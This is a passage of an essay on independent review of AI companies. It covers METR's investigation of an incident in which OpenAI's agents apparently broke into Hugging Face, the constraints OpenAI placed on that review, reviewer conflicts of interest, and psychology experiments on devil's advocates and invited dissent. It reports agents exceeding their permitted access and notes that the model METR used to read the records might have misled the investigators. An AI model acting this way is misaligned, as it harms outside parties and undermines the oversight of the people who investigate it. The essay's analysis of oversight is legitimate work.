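METR's visit to OpenAI was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after METR complained that the records were incomplete. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 records of agents' work instead of 285.

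METR still couldn't run the main model involved. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model involved in the incident, and had to use it to read most of the records because there were far too many for three people. METR admitted it couldn't rule out that this model had misled it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyze their training data, among other things.

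OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. METR was allowed to describe these terms, and it said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

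METR's published report still gave the public some of the models' reasoning in their own words. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complained that OpenAI's own report contained essentially none. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extreme restrictions and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have.

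That criticism is fair as far as the choice of questions goes. OpenAI accurately described the work as an independent investigation of alignment issues, but readers could easily assume that the investigators had also checked OpenAI's safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that after the incident, OpenAI announced it would isolate its test environments, restrict internet access, control access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and use more computing power to monitor models' reasoning.

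The attack itself is enough to explain the first three. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI had reason to restrict their internet access without being told to by an outside reviewer. OpenAI had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to advise it, and hadn't asked METR to assess its fixes. It deactivated the main model before METR made its findings, so METR couldn't run that model.

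METR may have influenced the monitoring more, since it spent most of its time studying the agents' reasoning. METR gave OpenAI private drafts before publication, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. This puts the review on rung one of the ladder and perhaps rung three. But OpenAI hasn't publicly identified a decision that would have been different without METR.

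The evidence that METR had influence is therefore stronger at Anthropic, which was under no pressure from an accident to act and corrected an earlier answer because of METR's question.

### Payment, access and personal ties

METR takes no payment from companies for these reviews, but it accepts free use of their models. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth during the OpenAI investigation. This probably didn't make its report more favorable, because METR used the credits to do the work OpenAI had asked for. The prospect of future access is a stronger incentive to be lenient, since METR can't do reviews like these without a company's permission.

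METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected its judgment when drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission is a reason to trust METR's honesty, but also to suspect that it would have written a somewhat harsher report if it had never needed to work with OpenAI again.

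To avoid this problem, Anthropic's policy is that reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with AI companies. METR doesn't depend on the companies' fees, but its influence and reputation depend partly on their cooperation. A strict reading of the rule might leave Anthropic with few qualified reviewers.

The policy also bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or whose family, romantic partners or housemates work there. It doesn't cover former colleagues. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, helped write Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. Ajeya Cotra, who made Open Philanthropy's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, now works at METR and was one of the investigators at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this tie affected METR's reviews of Anthropic, but in such a small field, reviewers will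 often know the people they review.

They may also have the same donors. A reviewer who refuses fees from AI companies may still depend on the philanthropists who pay for much of AI safety research. Anthropic's minimum conflict rules don't mention shared funders.

The best argument for using reviewers this close to a company is that others wouldn't know what to ask. METR had measured the abilities of several Claude models and had used a similar list of assumptions when evaluating an OpenAI model. An accountant or a government inspector might have accepted Anthropic's first answer about pressure on its model's reasoning, or never asked about it. Companies are also more willing to share confidential information with people they already trust.

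The argument against using trusted reviewers is that they may avoid certain subjects. In its two sabotage reviews, METR assessed whether the risk was as low as Anthropic claimed, not whether Anthropic should be taking that risk at all. Someone who thinks nobody should build these models is unlikely to be invited, and might refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

METR disputed a good deal within the questions it was given, which suggests that its closeness to the companies limited which questions it examined more than how it answered them. If so, companies could keep using expert reviewers but let someone else choose what the reviewers examine. Anthropic's trust can now do some of this by requesting a review, while OpenAI kept that choice.

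### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. As of early October, it wasn't clear who the evaluators would be, what they could see or what they could publish.

Embedding evaluators inside companies could solve the timing problem. An evaluator already inside Anthropic could have disputed the employee survey before the company released Opus 4.6, when a better test might still have affected the decision. OpenAI's investigators needed three visits to get reasonably complete data, which someone with permanent access might have obtained much sooner.

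But an evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months will probably become closer to them than METR's visitors did. The contract will therefore matter more, especially whether it lets the company remove an evaluator for asking about something the company would rather keep out of scope. If the company can also veto publication, outsiders may never learn that the evaluator objected.

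## Experiments on invited dissent and the feeling of being heard

Evaluators embedded in an AI company will criticize it at the company's invitation, as contest entrants and most reviewers do. Psychologists have tested whether invited disagreement improves decisions as much as spontaneous disagreement does. They have also tested whether people think a procedure is fairer when they get to speak, even if what they say can't change the result.

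### The devil's advocate who meant it

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the option a group prefers. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that people respond to someone playing this role the way they respond to someone who really disagrees. She published two experiments on the subject in 2001 and describes them in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

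In the first experiment, groups of four people discussed a personal injury case by computer, with partitions between them. They had to agree on compensation, and Nemeth knew from earlier tests that everyone would favor a low sum. Each participant received scripted messages. Two of the supposed group members agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high sum, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

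Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the position they already held.

One explanation is that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by having groups of four discuss a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same objections in every group, but played either a real dissenter or one of three devil's advocates. Participants didn't know what the first advocate believed, knew that the second disagreed with the position she was arguing, and knew that the third agreed with it.

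People who had faced the real dissenter later came up with more solutions and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates had much the same effect as one another, even though everyone knew the third was sincere. She differed from the real dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade her to change her position.

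This result is uncomfortable for anyone who commissions criticism, but it doesn't show that devil's advocates are useless. All four versions of the second experiment included a critic, so it can't show whether a devil's advocate is better than having no critic. Neither experiment tested whether people made better decisions. An injury case has no correct award, and someone with a long list of solutions can still choose a bad one.

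### When devil's advocates help

Other researchers have found that devil's advocates do help. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who didn't. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had groups of middle managers work on strategic decisions. The managers made better decisions with devil's advocacy than when they simply aimed for consensus. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to offer a rival plan as well as objections.

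Intelligence agencies use devil's advocates too. Stephen Coulthart reviewed research on the techniques their analysts use and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. His own experiment, with 21 graduate students, confirmed two of his other conclusions but not his finding that conflict improves analysis, so that finding depends on the review.

Schwenk's and Nemeth's results conflict less than they seem to, because the two made different comparisons. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth mainly compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter. Both results could hold if, for example, a group picked the best option 40% of the time by itself, 50% with a devil's advocate and 60% with a real dissenter. In that case, appointing a devil's advocate would help a manager whose staff all agree, but a manager who already has a real dissenter would do better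 to listen to that person.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested real disagreement and devil's advocacy in the same study. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially favored the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought information supporting the option it already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and confidence was an important part of the explanation.

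The 201 participants formed only 67 groups. Comparing one half of the groups with the other gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, much as the highest of GiveWell's noisy estimates tends to be too high. The finding that real dissent works better is more trustworthy than any estimate of how much better.

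Real and assigned dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied how people keep putting money into a losing option. Over several decisions, groups did this less if they both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate. But persisting isn't always a mistake, because an option that has lost money can still be the best one from now on.

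In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies of structured conflict techniques since 1969. The experiments favored devil's advocacy, while the studies of real organizations supported dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and none had a leader in charge. Managers were clearly involved in the organizations, so a technique may have worked there because someone senior insisted on taking it seriously.

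### When nobody has all the facts

Psychologists can measure decision quality directly with a "hidden profile", a problem that a group can solve only by pooling what its members know. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same four strengths of the first candidate. The second has six strengths, but each person knows only two, with no overlap. Each person therefore prefers the first candidate, although together they have the evidence that the second is better.

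Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), gave 135 groups of three a problem like this with four candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had started with the right answer. This result, from a problem with a correct answer, supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can be useful while being wrong.

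In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. A devil's advocate may help less when the facts are harder to piece together.

The choice of outcome matters because a group can improve on one measure and not another. Klocke (2007) tried interventions meant to make groups process information more carefully. The groups discussed more information but didn't make better decisions, although initial disagreement did improve decisions in groups that received no intervention. Counting only the facts mentioned would have made the interventions look successful. Nemeth's lists of thoughts and the information searches in the 2002 experiment could mislead in the same way, since both measure something that ought to lead to good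 decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

### Speaking after the decision

Experiments on reassurance measure how people feel about a procedure, whether or not it leads to a good decision. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a performance goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only after hearing that it was already set, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand, and so might have influenced the goal, rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke after the goal was set still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke.

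An institution that asks for criticism after making up its mind can therefore expect some of the goodwill it would get from asking earlier, but not all of it, because people also value the chance to affect the outcome.

People may not even need to speak to feel that a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. People were more likely to speak if they thought it would make a difference. If the same is true of contests, the critics who are most disillusioned with an institution will be the least likely to enter, and organizers may think their critics are friendlier than those critics really are.

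Studies of courts and politics suggest that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether they think the outcome is fair than on whether they think the procedure is. Fair procedures have a stronger effect on what people think of the institution. A fair contest may therefore improve a losing entrant's opinion of the organizers, even if the entrant is still annoyed about losing.

### Sincere critics who were invited

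The Catholic Church dropped the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the essayist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church listened to him and decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he still made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, but she doesn't show that he did.

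Nemeth presents Hitchens as an authentic dissenter, but he also resembles the third devil's advocate in her second experiment, because everyone knew what he believed and somebody had asked him to argue for it. The difference may be that the Church wanted his opinion, while the experimenter assigned the accomplice a role that happened to match the accomplice's own opinion. The experiment can't separate the effect of an invitation from the effect of an assigned role, because the devil's advocates were both invited to dissent and assigned the role.

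Much of the case for paid criticism depends on whether dissent is less stimulating because the critic is playing a role or simply because the critic was invited. If the role is the cause, contest entrants and reviewers who reach their own conclusions should be about as stimulating as uninvited critics, and the warning applies mainly to people paid to argue that "X is bad" whatever they find. If an invitation is enough, the warning applies to nearly everyone these institutions have paid. The role seems the more likely cause, since Nemeth's own explanation is that nobody can change a role-player's mind, which is not true of a sincere reviewer.

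Even a sincere contest entrant differs from a laboratory dissenter. Participants in the experiments couldn't choose who disagreed with them, while the organizers of the 2022 contest decided which entries to reward and publicize. Nemeth's dissenter also stayed for eight rounds, and Nemeth thinks dissent works partly because it persists. A contest entrant may post one essay and never hear from the judges again. A funded skeptic such as David Thorstad can persist for years, but an experiment that ends the same day can't show whether people eventually learn to predict his criticisms and stop listening.

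The participants also had no careers or grants at stake, and a majority that has already spent millions may be harder to persuade. Forecasters who argued about AI risk for weeks or months barely converged, even though they sincerely disagreed. That doesn't contradict Nemeth, who measured how widely people thought, not whether they changed their minds.

Nemeth is skeptical of red teams because they are another form of role-playing. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she suggests that the nearest substitute for a real dissenter is spending days writing the case against your own decision. GiveWell's red team, which spent two weeks on each charity, was closer to this than to a devil's advocate who speaks up in a meeting.

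Each experiment still suggests something that could be checked outside a laboratory.

| Result | Prediction about paid criticism |
|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues: a real dissenter prompts more solutions than a sincere devil's advocate | Staff who read a critique will think of more alternatives if they believe the author chose the conclusion than if they believe somebody assigned it |
| Schwenk: a devil's advocate is better than no critic | An internal red team will improve decisions most where nobody on the staff already disagrees |
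| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues: divided groups look for evidence more evenly | A grant committee that includes a skeptic will seek out more unfavorable reviewers than a unanimous committee with a devil's advocate |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues: disagreement helps a group pool its facts | Critics who have facts of their own will change more decisions than equally able critics who have read only the funder's documents |
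| Greitemeyer and colleagues: real and assigned dissent together reduce persistence | A funder will end failing grants sooner if its staff disagree about them and one person has the job of opposing renewal |
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley: people value speaking even when it is too late | Critics will think a funder fairer if it hears them out, even when they know that it has already made the grant |
| *Action or opportunity*: having the chance to speak is enough | People who could have entered a contest but didn't will think the organizer about as fair as entrants do |

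The last two predictions concern people who spoke or could have spoken, but the reassurance charge is mostly about donors and other readers who hear that a contest took place and never thought of entering. Neither experiment on speaking tested an audience like this. Nobody asked for these people's opinion, so they have less reason to feel that the institution respects them, but they also know less about whether it listened.

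A funder could test how potential donors react to criticism contests by showing each of them one of three descriptions of the same organization, chosen at random. The first wouldn't mention criticism. The second would mention that the organization had held a criticism contest with large prizes, and the third would add a list of decisions that the entries had changed. If the second description raised donors' trust almost as much as the third, the organization could get most of that increase by holding a contest without changing anything in response.
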